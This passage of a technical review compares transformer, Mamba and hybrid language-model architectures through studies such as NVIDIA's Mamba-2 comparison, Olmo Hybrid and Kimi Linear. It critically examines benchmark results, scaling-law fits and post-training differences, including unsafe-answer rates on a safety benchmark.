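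In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) later found direct evidence that a few components do this work. They cut Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's transformers, to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. The reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU but averaged only 39% on six tests of knowledge and common sense. Disabling either head cut the MMLU score to about 25% and left the other average unchanged. The first head summarizes each answer option in the last token of its line, and the second selects the summary of the correct option.

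Mamba models develop similar pairs of heads, but theirs shift less sharply from one token to the next, which blurs the boundaries between options. In the hybrid that Bick and colleagues examined, attention layers performed the second head's function instead. The models in their study had different training histories, so the comparison isn't matched, but the findings fit well with NVIDIA's matched results, including the hybrid's large lead over pure Mamba-2 on MMLU.

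The MMLU gap is therefore weak evidence against Betker, since it nearly disappeared with more training.

### Looking up a phone number

Mamba-2 also still trailed the transformer at looking up phone numbers after the longer training run. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test, in which the prompt contains a phone book of random names and numbers, followed by two solved examples and a request for one person's number. NVIDIA's transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, both Mamba models began to make mistakes when the phone book exceeded about 500 tokens. After 3.5 trillion, Mamba-2 still could not answer accurately beyond 1,000.

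The 3.5 trillion training tokens come to over 400 per parameter, about twenty times the ratio usually recommended for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. The hybrid, trained on the same tokens, was perfect on inputs of up to 5,500 tokens. Both facts make it harder to defend the claim by asking for still more training.

The state-space models retained some information about the entries, since their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places. Waleffe and colleagues call this "fuzzy memory". The models did better when the prompt named the person before the phone book instead of after it, but they still failed well before 4,096 tokens.

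Jelassi and colleagues had found the same weakness in Mamba when they compared it with Pythia transformers, both trained on the Pile. When the lookup task had 70 or more entries, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model. The Mamba model had the lower loss, so its failure at lookup is hard to attribute to poor training.

### How much a fixed-size state can hold

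A recurrent state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. With the weights fixed and the network always choosing the most probable token, each value leads to exactly one continuation, so the network can produce at most 2^b different copies. There are D^L possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. If all of them are equally likely, then

probability of a perfect copy ≤ 2^b / D^L

Jelassi and colleagues prove this bound for any network with a fixed-size state, however many parameters it has. Their example is a state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,050 tokens. A text of 2,060 random tokens exceeds that capacity by 156 bits, and the chance of copying it perfectly is at most 2^(−156). Each further token divides that limit by 50,000. Ordinary prose is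 more predictable than random tokens, so a network could store more of it, but a list of random phone numbers can't be compressed much.

The limit is much less restrictive for NVIDIA's Mamba-2. Each of its 56 layers keeps a state of 8,192 × 128 numbers, for a total of 58.7 million numbers, or about 940 million bits at 16 bits each. A random token from NVIDIA's vocabulary of 256,000 carries 18 bits, so by this count the state could hold about 52 million tokens. The counting argument proves that every network of this kind has some limit, but it can't explain why Mamba-2 failed at about 1,000 tokens, roughly 50,000 times fewer.

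One likely reason is that stored items interfere with each other. Each part of a Mamba-2 layer has keys of length 128, so it cannot keep all the items in even a 500-token phone book separate, and some information fades before the model receives the name to look up. Partly overlapping entries would be expected to produce answers with only some of the digits right.

Learning to use the state is also difficult. Jelassi and colleagues trained networks of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, which carry only about 1,400 bits. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. The researchers then trained networks to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly and tested them on longer strings. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as length increased, while the transformers' declined gradually. One transformer with a modified position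 encoding remained nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

A transformer can copy a text by taking the last few tokens it has written, finding where they occurred in the original and outputting the token that came next. Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for this, as long as no sequence of that length occurs twice in the original. Their trained transformer seemed to copy this way using sequences of about five letters, since its accuracy dropped when they planted repeated sequences of that length or longer.

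They also tested the effect of putting the question before the text. When a short key came after the text and the network had to output what had followed that key in the text, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training. When the key came first, Mamba handled longer texts perfectly, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. NVIDIA's models gained less from the same change, perhaps because they hadn't been trained on the task.

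### Why lookups barely affect the average loss

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the difference in loss between architectures comes from looking up earlier token pairs in ordinary text. The researchers pretrained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile. The main comparison covered transformers, an early RWKV and several convolutional networks. The researchers singled out tokens that a model could predict by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. For example, if a passage has mentioned Tim Rice, "Rice" is easy to predict after the next "Tim". They excluded pairs common enough in the training data for a model to have memorised them.

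These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the transformers and the other networks. At about 360 million parameters, RWKV's loss was 0.65 higher than the transformer's on these tokens and 0.01 lower on the rest. The gap over the whole text was about 0.03, close to the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the choice of random seed.

Another experiment tested whether attention helps for this reason. Adding three attention layers to a simple convolutional network of about 350 million parameters lowered its perplexity from 11.0 to 8.6, below the transformer's 9.4. Applying attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the text gave a perplexity of 9.5 and closed 85% of the gap on the repeated pairs. Applying it at random positions did not help.

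Arora and colleagues did not test Mamba, and most of the networks they tested mix tokens by rules that do not depend on the text. Their results suggest that text-dependent rules make lookup easier, so the 82% may not carry over to Mamba-2. They also tried only four learning rates in their synthetic recall tests, so those tests may have the problem that Okpekpe and Orvieto demonstrated.

### What a few attention layers restore

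The hybrid's advantage in lookup extended beyond phone books to needle tests, in which a model has to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. With a single fact hidden in 4,096 tokens, pure Mamba-2 found it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the version of the test. Most of its weakness appeared only when the text also contained similar facts as decoys. In three versions of the test with decoys, Mamba-2 scored 40%, 14% and 6%, the transformer 100%, 94% and 58%, and the hybrid 90%, 96% and 96%.

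NVIDIA also trained the transformer and the hybrid on another 50 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. On 13 synthetic tests at that length, the hybrid averaged 69.9% and the transformer 56.5%. Part of that difference comes from a test of following a chain of variable assignments, where the transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example and scored 0.4%, while the hybrid scored 79.9%.

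On nine long-document tests with more natural tasks, the transformer scored 1.4 points higher than the hybrid. Its lead came mostly from questions that require combining several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, where it scored 48.2 and the hybrid 41.9. The researchers suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the Mamba-2 layers, which have to store material before the question arrives. The hybrid was also more sensitive to the wording of prompts. When the researchers made small changes to the prompt on one of these tests, the original hybrid's score ranged from 10.6 to 16.2 and the transformer's from 15.3 to 17.7. They recommended comparing instruction-tuned hybrids with instruction-tuned transformers, which their study did not do.

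*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study first released in October 2025, varied the amount of attention more systematically. The models below have about 1 billion parameters and were trained on the same 60 billion tokens.

| Attention blocks : Mamba-2 blocks | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 2.725 | 54.0% |
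| 1 : 3 | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 1 : 5 | 2.735 | 53.3% |
| 1 : 12 | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| Mamba-2 only | 2.758 | 52.3% |

Every mixture in the table beat both pure networks. The model with a single attention block improved on pure Mamba-2's loss by about half as much as the best mixture did. Neighbouring rows differ so little that seed noise could change their order, but the mixtures ranked the same way by loss at 350 million parameters. Hybrids that started with an attention block did worse than either pure network. This is compatible with NVIDIA's finding that order made little difference, because NVIDIA's hybrids always started with a Mamba layer.

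Bae and colleagues then fine-tuned models pretrained with equal compute. Mamba-2 started with a slightly lower loss than the transformer, 2.736 against 2.750. After fine-tuning, the two scored about the same on SQuAD, but Mamba-2 did worse on the question-answering test TriviaQA, with 36.5 against 51.9, and on summaries of government reports, with 13.1 against 20.6. A hybrid with two attention blocks and eleven Mamba-2 blocks scored 51.7 on TriviaQA and 19.6 on the summaries. So a lower loss did not ensure better use of a long document, even after training on the task. These models had at most 3 billion parameters and far less training than NVIDIA's, although the study included contexts of up to 32,000 tokens.

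Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, found the same imbalance between recall and other skills. They trained 17 models with the same recipe on 100 billion tokens each, and limited attention to the latest 2,000 tokens. Hybrids outperformed the pure networks by 29.5% in recall and 7.3% in common-sense reasoning. Across the models, language-modelling performance correlated more strongly with common-sense scores (0.81) than with recall (0.54).

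Changing the data also improved recall. Lee and colleagues continued training a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on text in which they had inserted paraphrases of facts stated earlier, so that remembering those facts would help it predict what came next. Its recall score rose by 6.5 points and its common-sense score by 1.7. Recurrent networks may therefore be weak at lookup partly because remembering earlier facts does too little to help them predict ordinary training text.

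NVIDIA's experiment cannot measure the effect of changing the training data, because all the models in each round used the same data mix. After 3.5 trillion tokens, their average scores were within three points of one another, as Betker would expect. The models differed more on lookup tasks, but including four attention layers closed nearly all of that gap.

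## Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid: a 7-billion-parameter pair followed into post-training

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has trained two models that make it possible to compare a hybrid with a transformer after post-training, as NVIDIA's researchers recommended. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer. Merrill and colleagues developed Olmo Hybrid 7B, which replaces three in four of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and otherwise follows its recipe closely. They trained the hybrid through pretraining and three stages of post-training. They also ran a smaller scaling study in which the recipes matched exactly.

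### How closely the two models match

In Olmo 3, the attention layers that the team replaced attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. The remaining quarter of the layers attend to the whole text, and Olmo Hybrid keeps them. The large experiment therefore compares a sliding window with a recurrent state as a supplement to full attention, and provides little evidence about models without full attention.

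The two models also differ in several other ways.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Width and heads | 4,096 wide, 32 heads | 3,840 wide, 30 heads |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Pretraining data | Mix for Olmo 3 7B | Newer mix for Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning-rate schedule | Piecewise | Cosine decay to 10% of the peak |
| Mid-training data | Mix for Olmo 3 7B | Same mix with light extra filtering |
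| Mid-training batch | Original size | Twice the size |
| Position method for long texts | YaRN | DroPE |
| First post-training stage | Reasoning examples | Reasoning examples plus tool-use examples |

Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data that follows the main pretraining run. For this stage the team also adopted the procedure used for the larger Olmo 3 32B, which is to train on two different samples of 100 billion tokens and merge the resulting weights.

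The change in pretraining data is the most troublesome of these differences. The model card, Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, describes the newer mix as improved, so part of the hybrid's lead may come from better text. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training in preliminary experiments with the older mix, which suggests that the data do not fully explain the lead. The two learning-rate schedules stayed close for most of the run.

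### A scaling study with a single recipe

For the smaller study, the researchers trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, all with the same data and optimizer settings. They recorded the loss, averaged over 11 collections of text, after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 results per architecture.

They made one long run at each size instead of training a separate model for each budget, and lowered the learning rate to zero shortly before each of the five measurements. The 35 results therefore come from only seven runs. The confidence intervals below treat the results as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

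When the researchers fitted all five constants of the scaling law, the intervals were wide and the architectures' exponents were statistically indistinguishable. They then fixed both exponents at 0.22 and fitted only the other three constants.

| Constant | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| B (penalty for limited data) | 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0) | 83.7 (80.2 to 87.1) |
| A (penalty for limited size) | 71.8 | 70.1 |
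| E (irreducible loss) | 1.569 (1.54 to 1.60) | 1.597 (1.58 to 1.61) |

The intervals overlap for every parameter except B. If both models had the same E and A, the hybrid would reach any given loss with about 43% fewer tokens, a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.77.

But the transformer has the lower fitted value of E. The difference is within the margin of error, but it matters a great deal for large models, where little of the data penalty remains. With the constants in the table, the predicted loss after 6 trillion tokens is 2.206 for a 7-billion-parameter transformer and 2.205 for a hybrid of the same size. The slightly different values of A and E in the paper's appendix also predict a tie to within about 0.002. The fit that shows most clearly that the hybrid learns faster therefore also predicts that its advantage will have disappeared by the scale of the large run.

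The free fit predicts a lasting advantage for the hybrid, because it gives the hybrid a lower E than the transformer (1.60 against 1.65). Merrill and colleagues use this fit for their projections. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter hybrid needs 1.68 times fewer tokens than a transformer to reach a loss of 2.474 (interval 0.91 to 3.47), and that this factor grows to 1.89 at 70 billion parameters (interval 0.71 to 5.81). Of the six model sizes they project, only 3 billion parameters has an interval entirely above 1.

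The predictions for equal compute are similar. Up to 10^20 floating-point operations, which is within the range of the experiments, the hybrid's predicted loss is lower and the interval for the difference excludes zero. At 10^22, about ten times the compute of the largest run, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

The researchers found no clear evidence that architecture affects E, and the sign of the estimated difference depends on how they fit the curve. The results are therefore consistent with the cautious version of Betker's claim, which requires only that E be the same across architectures.

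### Mamba-2 falls behind at 1 billion parameters

The team also tested other recurrent layers and other mixtures under the same conditions. The scores below, in bits per byte, are for questions about mathematics, code and general knowledge. Like loss, they measure how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Architecture | 60M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
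| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Pure Mamba-2 began slightly ahead of the transformer and finished clearly behind it. The Mamba-2 hybrid led at most sizes but also lost at 1 billion parameters. That loss is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's and Meta's results, in which Mamba-2 hybrids beat transformers at 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. One possible reason is that Merrill and colleagues took the training settings from a transformer and did not tune them for Mamba-2. They also made the slightly unusual choice to give every Mamba-2 layer a feed-forward layer, because the models did worse without it.

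The column headings give nominal sizes. For example, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid in the 760-million column has 948 million parameters. The scaling fits use the exact counts.

The proportion of attention mattered less than the choice of recurrent layer. At 1 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet hybrids with attention in half, a quarter or an eighth of their layers scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675. Grouping the attention layers in the middle of the network gave 0.672.

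### An explanation in terms of learnable tasks

Merrill and colleagues think the hybrid learns faster because it can compute things that a transformer cannot. They illustrate this with short programs. In one kind, five variables repeatedly swap values and the model has to give the final value of one of them, which requires tracking the order of the swaps. In another, the model has to look up an entry in a long list. The hardest kind combines the two by storing the position to look up in one of the swapped variables.

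They prove that a hybrid can solve the combined task at any length. A recurrent network cannot, because the list eventually exceeds its memory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot either, if two classes of computational problem are different, as most theorists believe. The researchers then trained small four-layer networks on the task and reported the best run of each type. With 128 swaps and a list of 128 bits, the hybrid answered every test question correctly. The Gated DeltaNet network scored 64% and the transformer 54%, while guessing would score 50%.

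To connect such puzzles to ordinary text, the researchers extend the quantization model, an existing theory of scaling laws. In this model, language modelling consists of a huge number of separate tasks, some common and most rare. A network learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens, and its loss on those tokens then drops. Because task frequencies follow a power law, many sudden drops add up to a smooth loss curve.

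Merrill and colleagues also assume that each architecture can express only some of the tasks. A network can still approximate an inexpressible task by memorising many cases, but this takes more examples. Suppose that a hybrid can express every task, while a fifth of the tasks are inexpressible for a transformer and take it ten times as many examples. With an exponent of 0.22, the transformer's B would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 10^0.22 ≈ 1.13 times the hybrid's, which matches the ratio in the fitted scaling laws. But these figures are invented, and the ratio would fit equally well if about 8% of tasks were inexpressible and took a hundred times as many examples, so the value of B can't confirm the theory.

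The theory also offers two accounts of the irreducible loss. In the first, memorising enough cases eventually works as well as computing the answer, so both architectures approach the same loss. In the second, it never does, so the less expressive architecture's loss always stays higher. The researchers judge that the first account fits their data better. That would mean architecture affects only how quickly a model approaches that loss, much as Betker suggested.

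Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation itself. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues, which let a layer swap two stored values. Without negative eigenvalues, the small hybrid's score on the hardest programs fell from 100% to 57%. But the same restriction made no real difference to the language models. At 1 billion parameters, the restricted hybrid scored 0.667 bits per byte and the unrestricted one 0.669. If the hybrid learned faster because it could track swaps, removing that ability should have slowed learning.

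Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this potential conflict and note that even the restricted layer might express some tasks that a transformer cannot, though this is an open question. Training stability could also help explain why the hybrid learns faster. Sudden jumps in gradient size became more common as Olmo 3's training went on but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid's. The evidence for these explanations is considerably weaker than the evidence that the hybrid learns faster.

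### The large run

The 7-billion-parameter hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its final MMLU score with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19% to 58% fewer tokens. Ai2 describes the hybrid in its model card as roughly twice as data-efficient, which fits the MMLU result, but the loss result corresponds to a factor of about 1.5.

The hybrid's average loss on the scaling study's 11 text collections was 2.14 after 5.5 trillion tokens, and Olmo 3's was 2.17 after 5.9 trillion. The free fit had predicted 2.14 and 2.16. This supports the free fit over the one that predicted a tie, but the hybrid's better data mix could also have contributed to a difference this small.

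The lower loss did not bring higher scores on every test. These are the averages by subject, in per cent.

| Subject | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
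| Question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid trailed on code and question answering after pretraining, but led in every area after mid-training. Mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each raised both models' mathematics scores by more than 34 points, while the largest difference between the architectures in the table is 3.7 points. The choice of data mattered more here than the choice of layer, although mid-training also adds training and changes the learning rate.

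The researchers also ran four tests that had not been used to develop Olmo 3. After mid-training, the hybrid led by 6.5 points on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 2.7 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models were level on the other two tests, which cover code and mathematics.

### Retrieval from long texts

After mid-training, the team trained the hybrid on another 100 billion tokens to prepare it for longer texts. Olmo 3 marks positions by rotating its queries and keys. YaRN adapts these rotations to greater lengths, while DroPE removes them. The team tried both methods on the hybrid and released the DroPE version. These are the scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tests of long-text use.

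| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3, YaRN | Hybrid, YaRN | Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. The gain is only 6.0 points when both models use YaRN, and the other 8.1 come from switching to DroPE. The 6.0-point gain is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists Olmo 3's score at this length as 67.8 instead of 70.9.

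Merrill and colleagues suspect, however, that DroPE particularly suits hybrids, because their recurrent layers already supply information about position. If they are right, the best recipe depends on the architecture, and requiring both models to use YaRN handicaps the hybrid. They did not report results for Olmo 3 with DroPE, which would have helped test this.

Olmo 3 was ahead at 4,000 tokens, where its sliding-window layers still cover the whole text, but fell behind Olmo Hybrid as texts outgrew the window. This is roughly what one would expect if Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers pass on useful information from further back. Recurrent layers alone are not enough. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with a similar number of parameters and training tokens but a different recipe, scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and zero at 64,000.

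### The same preference data, different results

The team then applied three of Olmo 3's post-training stages to the hybrid. They trained it first on long written-out reasoning, then on examples of direct answers, and finally with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

New tool-use examples added about 2 billion tokens to the first stage's 45 billion. The other two stages used the same data as Olmo 3, about 2.2 million examples and 260,000 preference pairs. The table gives scores before and after DPO. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions. In AlpacaEval, another language model judges which of two answers is better.

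| Test | Olmo 3, before DPO | Hybrid, before DPO | Olmo 3, after DPO | Hybrid, after DPO | Hybrid's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 | +4.5 |
| BBH | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 | −12.0 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 | −6.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 | −13.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 | −10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 | +3.2 |
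| IFEval | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | −1.5 |
| IFBench | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 | +4.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 | +13.0 |

The hybrid finished 13.0 points ahead of Olmo 3 on AlpacaEval, but 12.0 behind on BBH and 13.4 behind on AIME 2024. Most of these differences arose during DPO, which improved both models' scores on all three tests. On AIME 2024, Olmo 3 gained 16.8 points and the hybrid gained 3.4. On AlpacaEval, Olmo 3 gained 21.5 and the hybrid gained 30.7.

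This is far more than one would expect from the pretrained models. The hybrid had a lower loss and did better at mathematics before post-training, and the two models were level on AIME 2024 just before DPO. Anyone who compared only the pretrained models, as most studies of architecture do, would have predicted the wrong winner on competition mathematics.

### Architecture, recipe or numerical error

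Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an account from the post-training side of the project, offers the guess that these differences arise because the hybrid is "a sufficiently different student model". Much of the early post-training data consists of answers written by stronger "teacher" models, and the best teacher for one base model may not be the best for another. On this view, the architecture changed what the hybrid learned in pretraining, which changed how it responded to the same post-training data. Nobody has yet tested this on the pair, for example by generating new answers with a different teacher and training both models on them.

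The post-training recipe may also suit transformers better than hybrids. Ai2 developed it over several generations of transformers and applied it to the hybrid largely unchanged. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the data would improve the hybrid's reasoning scores. The learning rate may matter too, since the paper gives only one for each stage. If a modest adjustment closed the gap on AIME, the differences would reflect how well the recipe fits each model more than what a hybrid can learn.

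The third candidate is numerical error when the model generates text. Small rounding errors in a recurrent state can accumulate over a long answer, a problem that affects attention layers less. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the team switched off two optimisations in the software that runs the model. When the team turned one of them back on but stored the recurrent state at higher precision, the scores were similar to those with it off, which suggests that rounding contributed to the drop.

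Numerical error probably does not explain most of the remaining deficit. According to Interconnects, the final evaluations already stored the state at the higher precision. And if errors that build up over long answers were the main cause, the deficit should have been largest after the first post-training stage, when the model writes out long chains of reasoning. At that stage the hybrid trailed Olmo 3 on AIME 2024 by only 3.4 points, 66.2 to 69.6. The deficit was largest after the later training on direct answers.

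Some of the difference may come from earlier in training. The two base models had different pretraining mixes and long-text methods, and Merrill and colleagues mention the long-text methods as a possible influence on post-training. There is also only one run of each model, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary with the random seed. A gap of twelve or thirteen points seems large for seed noise, but the leads of 1.5 and 4.0 points on the two instruction tests could easily be chance.

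Betker's claim has less support here than it did on loss, because nearly the same data in every stage produced two assistants with clearly different strengths. The remaining differences in the recipe could explain this, and the two might converge with enough training. But developers do not train on preference data until the model stops changing, and this stage was a single pass through the pairs. When post-training is that short, architectures that learn from the data at different speeds produce assistants that behave differently.

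The comparison also stops before reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's recipe. While preparing for that stage, the team found that the settings needed for numerical stability slowed the hybrid down. On prompts and answers of 32,000 tokens, the hybrid produced 654 tokens per second, about half of Olmo 3's 1,247, although later software changes recovered much of the lost speed.

### Safety tests cover only the transformer

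Merrill and colleagues did not examine safety. They name this as a limitation and suggest that future work test whether Olmo Hybrid behaves differently from transformers. Their post-training scores include no measure of refusal, flattery or deception. The instruction-following tests come closest, but they use single prompts and don't measure whether a model still follows an instruction after a long conversation.

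Olmo 3's side of the comparison is better documented. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. On one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after training on direct answers, and the direct-answer branch ended at 3.9%. The branch trained to reason at length ended at 7.6%. DPO raised the rate in both branches.

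The same study included models that Ai2 had trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the example answers. Their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% when the training rewarded instruction following to 55.7% when it covered general tasks. The choice of post-training objective can therefore change the unsafe rate by about 45 points within a single architecture, which is one row of the two-by-two experiment. An architecture effect of a few points would be easy to miss beside a change that large.

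Filling in part of the other row would require no new training. Ai2 has released a hybrid checkpoint for each of the three post-training stages, and each has a counterpart in Olmo 3. The hybrid checkpoints from before and after DPO would be especially informative, because DPO made Olmo 3 less safe and changed the hybrid's other scores by such different amounts. Anyone running the test would have to use the numerically stable settings for the hybrid, because errors in generating text could otherwise look like a change in how often it refuses.

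## Kimi Linear: the same recipe through reinforcement learning

The Olmo comparison stopped before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the rewards those answers receive. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took a hybrid and a transformer through this stage. The team designed the hybrid themselves, and most of them worked at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. They report that the hybrid outperforms full attention under an identical training recipe.

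### What the models share

The hybrid's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is a close relative of Gated DeltaNet. Its transition matrix is

A_t = diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

Gated DeltaNet decays each state by a single factor, whereas KDA uses a separate factor for each column, so it can keep some information while the rest fades. Kimi Linear has three KDA layers for every attention layer, the same ratio as Olmo Hybrid.

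The team compared Kimi Linear with a second hybrid, which has Gated DeltaNet layers instead of KDA, and with a transformer that uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a type of full attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. All three are mixture-of-experts models with 48 billion parameters. Their feed-forward layers are divided into 256 experts, and each token passes through eight of them, so about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. The team trained all three models on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same corpus, with the same optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. They are more closely matched than the Olmo pair, whose pretraining data differed.

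Like NVIDIA's hybrid, Kimi Linear has no position encoding in its attention layers. On eight tests with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it averaged 54.5, compared with 52.2 for the transformer and 51.8 for a version of Kimi Linear trained with rotary encodings. The hybrid's whole lead on long texts therefore depends on leaving out the position encoding, much as over half of Olmo Hybrid's lead came from DroPE. In both cases, this may be an advantage that only hybrids can use.

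### A small saving in compute

For the scaling study, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters on 39 to 128 billion tokens. They searched for the transformer's best settings at each size and reused them for the hybrid, which should favour the transformer if it favours either. *Kimi Linear* gives these fitted curves, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (10^15 operations per second for a day):

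Transformer: L = 2.3092 C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: L = 2.2879 C^(−0.0527)

The researchers conclude that the hybrid is about 1.16 times as compute-efficient. At 10 petaflop/s-days, the curves differ by 0.015 in loss, which is less than the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the choice of seed.

The transformer's curve is slightly steeper, as it was in the comparison with xLSTM. Taken literally, the fits imply that the transformer needs about 1.18 times the hybrid's compute to match the smallest models and 1.14 times to match the largest, and would need about 1.08 times at the scale of the 48-billion-parameter run. The hybrid's advantage would disappear at around 30,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly a hundred times the compute of that run. But changing either exponent by 0.0001 would move the crossing point by a factor of about three, so the fits are weak evidence that the curves ever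 cross.

Small design choices affected performance about as much as the choice between the hybrid and the transformer. In tests at the smallest scale, Kimi Linear had a validation perplexity of 5.65 and the transformer 5.77. Replacing the sigmoid function in Kimi Linear's output gate with swish, another common function, raised its perplexity to 5.81, which is worse than the transformer's.

The ranking could also depend on the text used to measure it. With fifteen KDA layers per attention layer, the hybrid had lower perplexity than the transformer on the training data (9.34 against 9.45) but higher perplexity on the validation data (5.82 against 5.77), which came from a quite different distribution. Both differences are about 0.01 in loss, so they could be noise.

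Two smaller studies give some outside support for the design. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers per attention layer, based on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compared several recurrent layers in models with 350 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens, and got the lowest validation loss from KDA trained with Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used in its scaling study.

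### Scores before reinforcement learning

The table gives averages calculated from the scores in *Kimi Linear*, along with some individual results. Instruction tuning here means training on the same set of example answers.

| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After pretraining** | | | |
| Average of 14 tests | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
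| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| **After instruction tuning** | | | |
| Average of 12 tests | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.7 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |

Kimi Linear led on 13 of 14 tests after pretraining and on 10 of 12 after instruction tuning. It tied with the transformer on MATH, and after tuning it trailed on EvalPlus and on LiveBench, a general test, so the paper's abstract overstates the results when it claims a sizeable lead on every task. On both averages, the gap between the two hybrids was larger than the gap between the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and the transformer, so "hybrid" is too broad a category to have one typical effect.

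Kimi Linear shows no sign of Olmo Hybrid's weakness at competition mathematics, but that weakness appeared during preference training, which this comparison did not include. Training on the same example answers seems to have slightly narrowed the gap between Moonshot's models. Kimi Linear's lead over the transformer fell from 3.8 points to 1.7 on MMLU-Pro and from 2.2 to 1.3 on MMLU. The lead barely changed on BBH, and on EvalPlus Kimi Linear went from slightly ahead to behind.

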